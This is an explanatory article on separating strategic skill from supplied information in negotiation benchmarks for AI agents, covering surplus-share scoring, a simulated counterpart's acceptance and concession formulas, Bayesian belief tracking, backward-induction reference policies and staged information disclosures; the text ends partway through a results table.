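# Separating strategic skill from supplied information in negotiation tests of AI agents

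## Why a negotiation score does not show skill by itself

Negotiation tests measure how well an AI agent bargains on someone's behalf. The agent is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in response to instructions. The evaluator gives it a role, a goal and a price limit, then lets it trade offers and messages with another party until they agree or give up. Firms already rely on such agents. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small supply contracts (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in the AI developer's own office, agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals on real belongings, worth just over $4,000, without human intervention. Anyone choosing an agent for this work wants to know whether it bargains well, but the price it got is weaker evidence of that than it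 looks.

### One item, one price

Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over one item. The item is worth 70 to the buyer, and the seller will not take less than 40. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices they will accept before walking away. Any price from 40 to 70 is acceptable to both. This is the bargaining range, which the negotiation literature calls the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. If the seller's limit were 80, the range would be empty and the right result would be no deal.

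Suppose a buyer who will pay at most 70 and a seller who will accept no less than 40 settle at 45. The buyer gains 25, and its surplus share is that gain divided by the width of the bargaining range, 25/30 or about 0.83. A negotiation that ends without a deal counts as zero. If the seller's limit were 20, the same price would give the buyer the same gain but a share of only 0.5, because the range would be 50 wide.

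A buyer seldom knows the seller's limit. Here, the agent is the AI system under test and the counterpart is the other party, which may be a program, another model or a person. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a Stanford test suite that gives the counterpart a private type, meaning facts it knows about itself and the agent does not. The type has three parts: the reservation price (the counterpart's limit), the urgency (how much pressure it is under to close a deal soon, from 0 to 1) and the stance (its bargaining manner, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Urgency and stance do not change what a given price is worth to anyone, but they do change the counterpart's behaviour, such as how readily it accepts and how far it moves between offers.

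### Deals closed and value captured

The simplest score is the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. It can identify a weak model. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues put 13 language models through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations each, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed only 52.2% of the feasible deals, those with a non-empty bargaining range. But an evaluator can learn almost nothing from the deal rate when comparing the stronger models. The agents that closed at least 97% of feasible deals took average surplus shares ranging from 0.522 to 0.694. Among them, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the lowest share despite having the highest deal rate of any model, 99.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share with a deal rate of 99.3%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.014 either side of each share, so chance does not explain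 the gap.

A crude rule that used no language model did just as well on deal rate. With each offer, it conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit. It closed 99.9% of feasible deals and took a share of 0.387.

Average surplus share equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share in the deals that closed, so when every agent's deal rate is near 1, the differences in score come from the share taken in closed deals. Losing a few deals can even raise an agent's score if it takes a large enough share of the rest. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, closed 95.1% of its negotiations, fewer than most of its rivals, but took an average of 0.721 of the range in those deals and finished second overall with 0.686.

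A deal rate counts every agreement as a success, even one that leaves a party worse off than no deal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, and 98.9% ended in agreement. But the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of their negotiations.

### Four sources of a good result

Surplus share is the better score, but it still measures an outcome, and a good outcome can have at least four sources. The agent may have reasoned well, had favourable circumstances, faced a weak opponent, or obtained information that spared it the hard part of the task. For instance, a seller may have revealed its lowest price in the second message.

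An agent's circumstances can affect its score more than its skill does. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had two copies of the same model bargain over a single good. When both copies knew both sides' limits and could exchange at most six messages, sellers run by Grok 4.7 took 98.7% of the gains if they made the opening offer and 17.4% if the buyer did. Market conditions also matter. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, found higher prices and fewer agreements where the seller had a monopoly. In a simulated freight market, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, found that one trained negotiator beat all eight of its rivals on the carrier side when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce instead, the share of rounds in which it won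 a customer fell from 62% to 16%. In the supply-contract study of Liang and Xu, the patience that the prompts assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in surplus division that the design produced, while model capability and two other factors together explained the remaining 10%.

An agent's negotiation score can depend more on its opponent than on the agent itself. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over consumer products in every pairing. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model shifted the buyer's average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points.

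*Project Deal* showed the same effect with real goods. One participant's agent bought a broken folding bike for $38 when Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, represented the seller, and for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 did. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 against Haiku buyers and $18.63 against Opus buyers. Part of that $5.55 gap is probably due to differences in the goods sold, since Anthropic put the gap at $2.45 when it compared Opus and Haiku buyers on the same items.

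Information is the least predictable of the four. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of one model trade groceries and varied which side knew the other's reservation price. Deal rates stayed between 97.5% and 100%, but the division of the surplus changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the buyer's share was 0.70 when only the seller knew the other's reservation price and 0.32 when only the buyer did. The informed side did worse in all five models tested, so an evaluator who took a high share as a sign of better information would have been wrong. *Used Car Salesbots?* attributes the difference to the offers. Uninformed agents opened ambitiously, beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more.

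### Why pairing models could not locate the fault

Earlier evaluations mostly paired one language model with another and compared final outcomes, which mixes all four sources together. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, played 60 games for each ordered pair of models and reported win rates and average payoffs. In their resource-trading game, GPT-4 won 76% of decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. In 20% of its price negotiations, GPT-3.5 misread its instructions to mean that it should sell for exactly its production cost. The researchers found this mistake by reading logs, as it could not be identified from the scores. GPT-3.5's blunders also made stronger opponents play worse. In one game, GPT-4 twice corrected an impossible proposal and then offered away most of its own money. *The Illusion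 of Rationality* (2025) called these results outdated because newer models had replaced the ones tested, but the design remained in use. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, correct statistically for role and for who speaks first. This makes the ranking fairer, but each model's skill is still one number estimated from its results against other models. As Zhang and colleagues argue, the opposing model is a black box with unknown preferences. When an agent does badly against it, nobody can tell whether the agent misjudged its counterpart, judged it correctly but made poor offers, or met a counterpart that happened to play well.

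### Changing only what the agent knows

A controlled experiment can separate skill from supplied information. The evaluator replays the same episode, with the same reservation prices, counterpart and rules, and changes only what it tells the agent about the other side. This change is an information intervention, and each version of the test is an information condition. Zhang and colleagues run such interventions against a simulated counterpart whose private type the evaluator knows, and use the differences between conditions to split an agent's shortfall into parts.

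Erdogan and colleagues varied the information given to both sides of a market at once. In one condition, their bargaining agents learned only whether a profitable deal existed. In the other, they learned the exact limits of both parties. For pairs of Grok 4.7 agents with six messages, the fuller disclosure raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%. Among the agreements reached, a balance score that equals 1 for an even split and 0 when one side takes everything fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The markets, models and rules stayed the same, so the disclosure is the natural explanation for these changes. But both agents received the extra information, so the result describes the pair. To learn about one agent, the evaluator has to inform only that agent and control the counterpart's behaviour.

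In a minimal negotiation test, a buyer values an item at 70 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts any offer at or above its reservation price, which is equally likely to be 20 or 40. The buyer only needs to compare offers of 20 and 40, because an offer between them wins over the same seller as 20 at a higher price, and an offer above 40 pays more than necessary. Offering 20 earns 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. Offering 40 always earns 30. Without further information, 40 is the best offer, and no strategy can raise the expected gain above 30.

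Now the evaluator gives the buyer a signal about the seller's price that is right 80% of the time. After a signal of "20", the probability that the price really is 20 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and an offer of 20 earns 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, which beats the certain 30 from offering 40. After a signal of "40", an offer of 20 would earn only 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, so the buyer should still offer 40. Each signal comes up half the time, so the best play earns 35 on average. If the evaluator reveals the true price instead, the best play earns 50 when the price is 20 and 30 when it is 40, an average of 40.

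| What the evaluator tells the agent | Best offer | Deals closed by best play | Average gain from best play | Average gain from always offering 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 40 | 100% | 30 | 25 |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | 20 after "20", 40 after "40" | 90% | 35 | 25 |
| The true reservation price | 20 or 40, to match | 100% | 40 | 25 |

The last column shows an agent that offers 45 whatever the evaluator tells it. It closes every deal and earns 25 in every condition. The best player in the middle row has a lower deal rate, because it loses one deal in ten when the signal it trusts is wrong, but it earns 10 more on average.

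But an agent can also produce a flat row of results by playing correctly. Offering 20 after a signal of "20" beats the safe 30 only if the signal is right more than 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. An agent given a 55% signal should therefore ignore it and keep offering 40. The evaluator needs to work out what the information was worth before blaming an agent for not profiting from it.

Another agent offers 20 when it knows only the odds of each seller price. Over many episodes it gains 25 on average, the same as the agent that always offers 45. If the evaluator reveals the seller's price and the first agent matches it, that agent's average rises to 40, while the agent that always offers 45 still gains 25.

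## Building a counterpart whose secrets the evaluator knows

To change only what the agent knows, an evaluator needs a counterpart that follows the same rules in every information condition. The counterpart can be a person, a language model or a fixed program, and the choice affects what the evaluator can conclude.

Testing an agent against people gives the most direct evidence of how it would do against them. The post *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperformed trained MBAs. But an evaluator cannot erase a person's memory of an episode and replay it with them. The evaluator can assign the person a reservation price, but cannot know how likely they were to accept a slightly lower offer than the one the agent made.

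A language model can bargain in ordinary language, as a person does, and is cheaper. Zhu and colleagues favour live play between models because fixed test questions soon become too easy. The evaluator can write a reservation price and a level of urgency into the model's instructions but does not know how strongly the model will act on them. The results show which agents get better prices from that model, but not how well an agent could have done.

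When the counterpart is a program, it follows formulas that the evaluator wrote, so the evaluator knows its hidden type and the probability of every response. The evaluator can therefore calculate the best possible play and compare the agent's play with it. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, a seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes every episode reproducible. *PrefBench* similarly uses a simulated car buyer whose valuation and patience are hidden from the agent selling to it. The drawback is that people may not behave like these programs.

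### Why more information should not hurt

A negotiation against a fixed program is a decision problem, because only the agent makes choices and everything else follows set probabilities. In such a problem, giving an optimal player more information cannot lower its average result.

The proof is short. Suppose the best plan without the information earns 30 on average. A player who receives the information can still follow that plan and earn 30. It needs to depart from the plan only when the information makes another one better on average, so its result cannot fall below 30. In symbols, if *a* is a complete plan for the negotiation, *s* is the information received and E is an average over the possible counterparts,

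average over *s* of [ max over *a* of E(gain | *a*, *s*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(gain | *a*)

This is a standard result in decision theory, associated with David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments and Ronald Howard's on the value of information. It holds under these conditions:

- The counterpart responds only to its own type and to the moves it observes. It does not change its strategy because the agent knows more. Against an opponent that adapts in this way, information can hurt.
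- The information is free. Receiving it uses up no rounds and rules out no moves.
- The player knows how common each type is and how reliable the information is.
- The result is an average over many episodes, so even the best player can lose from information in a single one.
- The player maximises the quantity that the evaluator scores. A player who maximises its gain in money cares most about wide bargaining ranges, so its average surplus share could fall while its average gain rises.

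Real agents may violate the third condition, because they take the standard test without being told how common each type is. An agent that starts with wrong assumptions may do worse when given accurate information. But neither the counterpart nor the task has become harder, so the agent is still the likely cause of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they gave GPT-4o-mini the simulator's formulas and told it the counterpart's urgency, stance and general pattern of behaviour, but not its reservation price. In episodes without written messages, the model's average surplus share fell from 0.201 to 0.145 (the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap), even though an optimal player could have ignored the extra text and done no worse.

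A language model can also meet the first condition if its instructions and internal settings stay the same and nobody tells it that the agent knows more. But the evaluator cannot write down the probabilities of the model's responses and therefore cannot calculate what the information was worth.

### How the simulator bargains

The simulator can play either side. In the example below, the simulator is the seller and the agent is a buyer with a limit of 70. Prices run from 0 to 100, and the two sides have ten rounds to agree. When the simulator is the buyer, the same formulas apply with the price directions reversed.

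Zhang and colleagues divide the episodes equally among three regimes. In the overlap regime, the simulator draws a midpoint and a width for the bargaining range, then sets the buyer's limit half the width above the midpoint and the seller's half the width below. In the no-deal regime, it swaps the two limits, so the range is empty. The urgency-shift regime uses the same prices as the overlap regime but draws the counterpart's urgency from a distribution with a higher average. The simulator also draws a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, usually with equal odds.

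Because both limits come from one draw, the agent's own limit is a clue to the counterpart's. Half of the feasible bargaining ranges were between 17 and 32 wide. A buyer that has a limit of 70 and expects a deal to be possible can therefore guess that the seller's limit is probably around 40 to 55.

The seller's first offer is

first offer = limit + harshness × adjustment × (100 − limit) + noise

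The simulator draws harshness at random between 0.2 and 0.8 once per episode and hides it from the agent. The adjustment is 1 − 0.3 × urgency, plus 0.15 for an aggressive seller or minus 0.15 for a conciliatory one. The noise has a standard deviation of 2. A neutral seller with a limit of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 has an adjustment of 0.85, so before noise it opens between 50.2 and 80.8. An opening of 65.5 from a neutral seller with the same urgency could come from any limit between 0 and about 58. Without the random harshness, an agent that knew the formula could nearly work out the limit from the first price.

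When the buyer makes an offer, the seller never accepts less than its limit. For any other offer, the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). This function turns a score *g* into a number between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving 50%. With the default parameters, the score is

*g* = 6*f* + *u* − 2(1 − √(*k*/*K*)) + *ρs* + *ξh*

- *f* is the distance of the offer above the seller's limit, as a fraction of the price scale.
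- *u* is the seller's urgency, from 0 to 1.
- *k* is the current round and *K* the last one. This term makes the seller reluctant in early rounds and shrinks to zero by the end.
- *s* is the buyer's recent concession speed, meaning the average change over up to three of its latest moves, as a fraction of the price scale. A rise counts as positive.
- *h* equals 1 if the buyer's latest increase was less than 10% of the price scale, which the simulator treats as rigidity, and 0 otherwise.
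- *ρ* and *ξ* (the Greek letters rho and xi) set how much concession speed and rigidity matter. They depend on the seller's stance and on a preset pattern of behaviour, called its family.

Suppose the buyer offers 30, 36 and 42 in the first three rounds and 48 in round 4. The seller's limit is 40, so *f* is 0.08. The buyer has raised its offer by 6 each round, so *s* is 0.06, and because 6 is less than 10, *h* is 1. For a neutral seller in the Candid family, *ρ* is −0.25 and *ξ* is 0. The score is 0.48 + 0.5 − 0.735 − 0.015 + 0 = 0.23, and the seller accepts with a probability of 56%.

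If the seller does not accept, it usually makes a counter-offer. It closes a fraction *λ* (lambda) of the distance between its last offer and its limit:

new offer = last offer − *λ* × (last offer − limit) + noise

*λ* = 0.12 + 0.28*u* − *λ*₂*m* + stance adjustment

*m* is the buyer's average recent concession, which is also 0.06 in this example, and *λ*₂ sets how strongly the seller reacts to it. The minus sign means the seller concedes less to a buyer who concedes quickly. The stance adjustment is 0.10 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one, and −0.10 for an aggressive one. The simulator keeps *λ* between 0 and 1 and prevents the seller from raising its price or going below its limit.

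For the neutral seller, *λ*₂ is 0.50, so *λ* is 0.12 + 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.23. If its last offer was 60, it moves 23% of the way to 40 and asks for 55.4, before noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the same limit, urgency and history, the three stances give quite different responses:

| Seller's stance | Chance of accepting 48 | Share of the distance conceded (*λ*) | Counter-offer after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
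| Conciliatory | 66% | 0.34 | 53.2 |
| Neutral | 56% | 0.23 | 55.4 |
| Aggressive | 43% | 0.10 | 58.0 |

Conciliatory and aggressive sellers differ in acceptance mostly because of how they respond to rigidity. When a buyer holds firm, a conciliatory seller becomes more willing to accept its offer and an aggressive seller becomes less willing. The threshold for rigidity is high compared with a typical bargaining range, so a buyer with a range of 30 that gives up a fifth of it every round still counts as rigid.

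The seller can also end the talks without a deal. It does this only from round 5 onwards, and only in response to an offer below its limit. Its probability of leaving is 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), where

*w* = −4.5 + 30*d* + 1.5*c*

The shortfall *d* is how far the offer falls below the limit, as a fraction of the price scale, and *c* is a clock that runs from 0 in round 5 to 1 in round 10. If the buyer offers 30 to a seller whose limit is 40, the seller has an 18% chance of leaving in round 5 and a 50% chance in round 10. With an offer of 38 in round 5, the chance is only 2%. Zhang and colleagues left urgency and stance out of the walk-away probability because both already affect acceptance and counter-offers.

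### Six families and a separate voice

A family is a set of parameters for these formulas, along with rules for the tone of the seller's messages. Zhang and colleagues defined six families and did not tell the agent which one it faced.

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | What the tone reveals about stance | Standard deviation of price noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weak | Informative | 1 |
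| Taciturn | Weak | Nothing | 1 |
| Expressive | Strong | Informative | 3 |
| Strategic | Strong | Nothing | 3 |
| Stochastic | Moderate | A little, with much noise | 8 |
| Adversarial | Strongest | Always tense and pressing | 1 |

Candid and Taciturn sellers have the same economic parameters, so a difference in an agent's results between them reflects the agent's response to tone. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic sellers. But comparing Candid with Expressive does not isolate the effect of the seller's reaction to the agent's offers, because Expressive sellers also have three times as much price noise.

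The family matters most when the seller is aggressive. In the round worked out above, an aggressive seller has a 43% chance of accepting 48 in the Candid family, 36% in the Expressive family and 25% in the Adversarial family. For a neutral seller, the chance drops only from 56% in the Candid family to 55% in the Expressive family. Aggressive sellers also make up 80% of draws in the Adversarial family, compared with a third in each of the other two families.

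The simulator first chooses its action and price, then draws two hidden labels that cue its message. One sets the sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and the other sets the posture (conceding, holding or pressing). In the Candid and Expressive families, the labels depend partly on the seller's stance. The sentiment label is positive about 75% of the time for a conciliatory seller, 25% for a neutral seller and 2% for an aggressive seller. A language model, GPT-5.2, receives the action, the price, the two labels and a short summary of the history, and writes a message to match. It cannot change the action or the price.

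This separation let Zhang and colleagues switch off the messages for three models in the overlap regime without changing the bargaining rules. Without the messages, average surplus share rose from 0.670 to 0.706 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.588 to 0.630 for Grok 4.20 and from 0.188 to 0.216 for GPT-4o-mini. Only Grok's increase is statistically distinguishable from zero on this measure, but among closed deals Claude's is too. An optimal player could have ignored the messages, so Grok's lower share when it read them suggests a weakness in its own play.

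### Calculating what the agent could have known

Because the evaluator knows the formulas, it can calculate the posterior, meaning the probability of each private type given everything observed so far. It starts with the odds from which the simulator draws types. After each move, it multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that such a seller would have made that move. It then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

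new probability of a type = old probability × chance of the observed move from that type ÷ total of these products over all types

The likelihood of an observed counter-offer is the probability that the seller neither accepts nor leaves, multiplied by the probability density of the price it asks for and the probabilities of the two labels.

Suppose the buyer thinks three Candid sellers are equally likely, each with an urgency of 0.5. The buyer offers 48 as before. The seller, whose last offer was 60, refuses and asks for 58 in a message with a negative sentiment label. The calculation below leaves out the posture label to keep it short.

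| Possible seller | Before the move | After the refusal and the price of 58 | After the negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, limit 40 | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Neutral, limit 55 | 33% | 54% | 29% |
| Aggressive, limit 40 | 33% | 45% | 70% |

The small concession nearly rules out a neutral seller with a limit of 40, which would have dropped to about 55.4. The price doesn't distinguish the other two possibilities, because an aggressive seller far above its limit and a neutral seller close to its limit make almost the same counter-offer. The tone makes the aggressive seller more likely. The difference affects the buyer's next move, because a seller with a limit of 40 may still accept 48, while one with a limit of 55 never will.

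The evaluator cannot do this for every possible reservation price and urgency, so it uses a grid. Zhang and colleagues use five levels of urgency and the three stances. They give the spacing between reservation prices as 50, which would leave only two or three values on a scale from 0 to 100, but their total of about 300 types implies about 20 values, roughly 5 apart. With either spacing, the posterior is exact for the grid but only approximate for the simulator.

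The posterior also depends on the hidden tone labels and the parameters of the family in play. The agent has neither, and must infer the tone from the wording. It can therefore reason perfectly from what it sees and still be less certain than the evaluator.

### Finding the best play by working backwards

The evaluator can now calculate the reference policy, the strategy with the highest expected gain against this simulator. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by backward induction, which starts with the last round and works towards the first.

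Suppose the buyer knows that the seller is neutral, with a limit of 40 and an urgency of 0.5. The buyer has kept offering 48, and in round 10, the last round, the seller's latest offer is 49.6. Accepting it earns 70 − 49.6 = 20.4. Repeating the offer of 48 has a 73% chance of earning 22 and otherwise ends in no deal, so it earns 16.0 on average. Accepting is the best move, so reaching this position is worth 20.4.

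In round 9, the seller offers 53, and the buyer would earn 17 by accepting. If the buyer offers 48 instead, the seller accepts with probability 0.706, and the buyer earns 22. Otherwise the seller comes down to about 49.6, and the buyer reaches the round 10 position, worth 20.4. Offering 48 therefore earns an average of 0.706 × 22 + 0.294 × 20.4 = 21.5, so the buyer should do that rather than accept 53. The evaluator repeats this calculation back to round 1 to find the best move for every position.

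When the type is unknown, a position must include the posterior as well as the recent offers. To value a possible offer, the evaluator considers each counter-offer that each type might make, updates the posterior, and looks up the value of the resulting position in the next round. It then averages these values over the types and their counter-offers. Zhang and colleagues keep this calculation manageable by limiting prices to about 50 levels.

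The reference policy also receives the hidden labels directly. By the result on free information, this cannot lower its expected gain, so it sets an upper bound for agents that have to read the messages. But the bound is only as accurate as the grid, and some fully informed agents did better than the computed policy. On the standard test, GLM-5.1 came closest, with 76.8% of the reference policy's surplus, while GPT-4o-mini obtained 22.2%.

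The reference policy is the best play against this simulator, but it could be poor play against a person. A buyer that knows the seller's limit is 40 can offer 40 in all ten rounds. By the formulas above, a neutral Candid seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of accepting at some point, which gives the buyer the whole bargaining range. Even an aggressive Adversarial seller with the same urgency has a 96% chance of accepting. The buyer loses nothing by waiting, and the seller never walks out over an offer at its limit. Many people would refuse to give up the entire gain to a buyer that never raised its offer.

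### What a hand-written opponent leaves out

Zhang and colleagues drew on research about first offers, concessions and deadlines, but did not estimate the simulator's parameters from human negotiations. The research may support the idea that urgent sellers accept offers more readily, but it does not establish the size of the effect used in the formula. The simulator also covers only the price of one item, so it cannot test whether an agent finds trades across several issues, such as a higher price for faster delivery.

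The simulator's largest omission is persuasion. None of its formulas for acceptance, counter-offers or walking away uses the agent's messages. In one logged episode, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling to a simulated buyer with a limit of 82.6. It asked for 88, then 83, then 79, describing its prices as fair and reflecting real value, and the buyer accepted 79. The same prices without any messages would have had the same chance of success. The simulator can therefore show whether an agent reacts badly to its counterpart's messages, but not whether the agent's own messages are persuasive.

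The program also never infers the agent's reservation price. A buyer that announces "I can pay up to 70" gets the same counter-offers as one that keeps its limit secret, whereas a human seller would probably hold out for a price close to 70. Zhang and colleagues provide an optional check that flags such messages, but the disclosure does not lower the agent's surplus share. An agent that reveals its limit could therefore score well on this test but lose money in a real negotiation.

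## Choosing what to tell the agent

An evaluator who wrote the counterpart's formulas can disclose any part of them to the agent. Each disclosure spares the agent one piece of work, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the agent had been losing surplus on that piece.

| What the evaluator discloses | What the agent still has to work out | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The rules: the formulas and the parameters of every family | Which counterpart it faces, and what to offer | The agent had misjudged how counterparts behave in general |
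| The counterpart's family | Urgency, stance, reservation price, offers | It had misjudged how this counterpart reacts, or how far to trust its tone |
| Urgency and stance | Reservation price, offers | It had misread pressure or manner |
| A summary of the posterior | What to offer when the facts remain uncertain | Its beliefs were worse than the evidence allowed |
| The reservation price | How close to that price to offer | Not knowing the limit was costing it surplus |

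How much one fact helps an agent can depend on which others it already has. In the earlier example of three possible sellers, a refusal and a price of 58 left two serious candidates, a neutral seller with a limit of 55 and an aggressive one with a limit of 40. An agent that knows the formulas and then learns that the seller is aggressive can conclude that the limit is 40. Without the formulas, it can infer little about the limit from learning that the seller is aggressive. A test that adds facts one after another therefore measures how much each one helps in that order, and another order could give different results.

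Test designers must also decide what to tell agents in the uninformed condition. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told theirs that the other side's reservation price was equally likely to lie anywhere between two stated bounds. Erdogan and colleagues similarly gave every agent in their bargaining game a range of 20 to 100. The standard TERMS-Bench prompt includes no such odds, and the omission may account for some of an agent's shortfall.

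The wording can also reveal more than the evaluator intends to test. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave only the seller the other side's reservation price, they also told the seller that the buyer did not know the seller's. These informed sellers made softer opening offers, which could be a response to either statement. To measure the effect of the price alone, an evaluator would tell both informed and uninformed sellers that the buyer does not know their reservation price.

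### No model, a learned model and a perfect model

Researchers in automated negotiation compared levels of information long before language models could bargain. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a program gains anything by learning its opponent's preferences as it negotiates. This was in doubt because programs that did not try to learn them had won the field's annual competition.

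The negotiations covered several issues at once, and each program had its own private score, from 0 to 1, for every possible agreement. The researchers used a simple bidding rule that sets a target score, collects the bids that meet it about equally well, and offers the one that looks best for the opponent. They kept the rule and changed the opponent model used to judge which bid looked best. The rule had either no model, one of six models that learned from the opponent's bids, or a perfect model containing the opponent's true preferences. The experiment consisted of 17,920 matches across seven scenarios against eight opponents.

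| Average score | No model | Best learned model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute deadline in real time | 0.7125 | 0.7260 | 0.7285 |
| Rounds with unlimited computing time | 0.7050 | 0.7199 | 0.7235 |

The best learned model closed 84% of the gap between no model and a perfect one in real time, and 81% with unlimited computing time. But the worst learned model in the real-time matches scored 0.7077, which was worse than having no model. It was slow, so its matches averaged 4,836 rounds, compared with 7,352 without a model. With unlimited computing time, the same model scored 0.7124 and did better than no model. The rule that more information cannot hurt an optimal player assumes that using the information takes no time or other resources. In the real-time matches, the program lost more by playing fewer rounds than it gained from the model.

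The perfect model also showed the researchers how much an agent could gain from learning. The gain was about 0.04 in the largest scenario, which had 188,160 possible agreements, and only about 0.001 in the small ones. A learned model that gains nothing in a small scenario may therefore still be accurate, since even a perfect model adds very little there. Coehoorn and Jennings had run a similar three-way comparison in 2004, using a model prepared before the negotiation began.

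This method also applies to language models, with one complication. The bidding rule used a learned model and a perfect model in the same way, so the difference in score came from the quality of the model. A language model, however, both forms the beliefs and chooses the offers, so text that corrects its beliefs may also change how it bargains, for instance by making it more cautious or distracting it.

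### Exact values and coarse summaries

An evaluator can disclose a fact exactly or only roughly. Suppose a buyer values an item at 70 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller whose lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be 20, 30, 40 or 50.

| What the evaluator tells the agent | Best offer | Average gain from best play |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 40 | 22.5 |
| Whether the limit is above or below 35 | 30 if below, 50 if above | 30 |
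| The exact limit | The limit itself | 35 |

The coarse summary is worth 7.5, or 60% as much as the exact limit, and the agent still has to work out what to offer. After learning that the limit is below 35, a buyer that offers 20 earns 25 on average, while one that offers 30 earns 40. A buyer that knows the exact limit only has to offer that amount. Coarse disclosures are therefore better for testing reasoning, and exact ones are better for finding the highest possible score.

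Erdogan and colleagues compared the two kinds of disclosure across ten models. In one game, two copies of a model swapped units of two goods that they valued differently. In the coarse condition, each agent learned how the other ranked the goods, and in the full condition, it learned the other's exact values. Exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%.

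GPT-6 Sol's drop came partly from its agents using the exact values to claim more for themselves. In markets that gave the second mover more opportunity to do this, exact values raised the second mover's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first mover's by 22.5. An evaluator who scored only the second mover would have counted the disclosure as a success.

Whether a ranking is enough also depends on the number of goods. When Erdogan and colleagues increased it from two to ten, exact values gave higher joint gains than rankings for nine of the ten models, and GPT-6 Sol's result barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values when there were two goods, rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. When there are only two goods, knowing which one the other side prefers is almost enough to determine which way to trade, but an agent trading ten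 has to compare many possible bundles, and a ranking does not give it the numbers to do so. Both sides received the information, as in the bargaining game, so these results describe how the pair performed together.

### Telling the agent once or in every round

The simulated counterpart's family, urgency, stance and reservation price stay the same throughout an episode, so the evaluator can state them once in the agent's opening instructions. The posterior changes with every move, so providing it only at the start would give the agent little more than the initial odds.

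Zhang and colleagues therefore send the agent a fresh summary of the posterior in each round. It gives the average reservation price and an interval that contains the true price with 90% probability. It also lists the average urgency, the probability of each urgency level and each stance, and the entropy, a single measure of overall uncertainty. They chose a summary over the full list of about 300 types because that list depends on how the evaluator spaces and orders the grid.

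But the summary leaves out which limit goes with which type of seller. In the example of the three sellers, the evidence finally pointed to an aggressive seller with a limit of 40 (70%) or a neutral seller with a limit of 55 (29%). The summary would give an average limit of about 44, an interval from 40 to 55, and a 70% chance that the seller is aggressive. No seller in the example has a limit of 44, and the neutral seller would reject an offer of 44. The agent also cannot tell from the summary that the neutral seller has the higher limit. If an agent gains nothing from the summary, these omissions may be part of the reason.

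An agent that receives an updated posterior in every round also gets a reminder to think about its counterpart before each offer, unlike an agent that read the counterpart's type once, ten rounds earlier. A difference between the two agents could come from that reminder. The evaluator can give both agents the reminder by restating the fixed facts in every round too.

The number of rounds also affects how much it helps to give agents information at the start, since they can learn from each other by talking. In the two-good trading game, Erdogan and colleagues extended the conversations from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's joint gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when its agents began with no information about each other's values, and by only 2.8 points when they began with the exact values.

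### Five levels of disclosure

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of different disclosures against a fixed counterpart. They used five levels of disclosure, each adding to the one before, and ran every level with and without the counterpart's written messages. They used GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Each combination of model, level and message setting had 720 episodes, ten for every way of combining the three regimes, six families, two roles and two choices of who opens. The hidden types were the same at every level. The table gives average surplus shares for the roughly 480 of each 720 episodes in which a deal was possible.

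| Level | What the evaluator adds | GPT-5, messages off | GPT-5, messages on | GPT-4o-mini, messages off | GPT-4o-mini, messages on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 0.558 | 0.522 | 0.201 | 0.210 |
| L1 | The formulas and the parameters of all families | 0.610 | 0.572 | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| L1F | The counterpart's family | 0.608 | 0.585 | 0.141 | 0.175 |
| L2 | Its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.615 | 0.145 | 0.180 |
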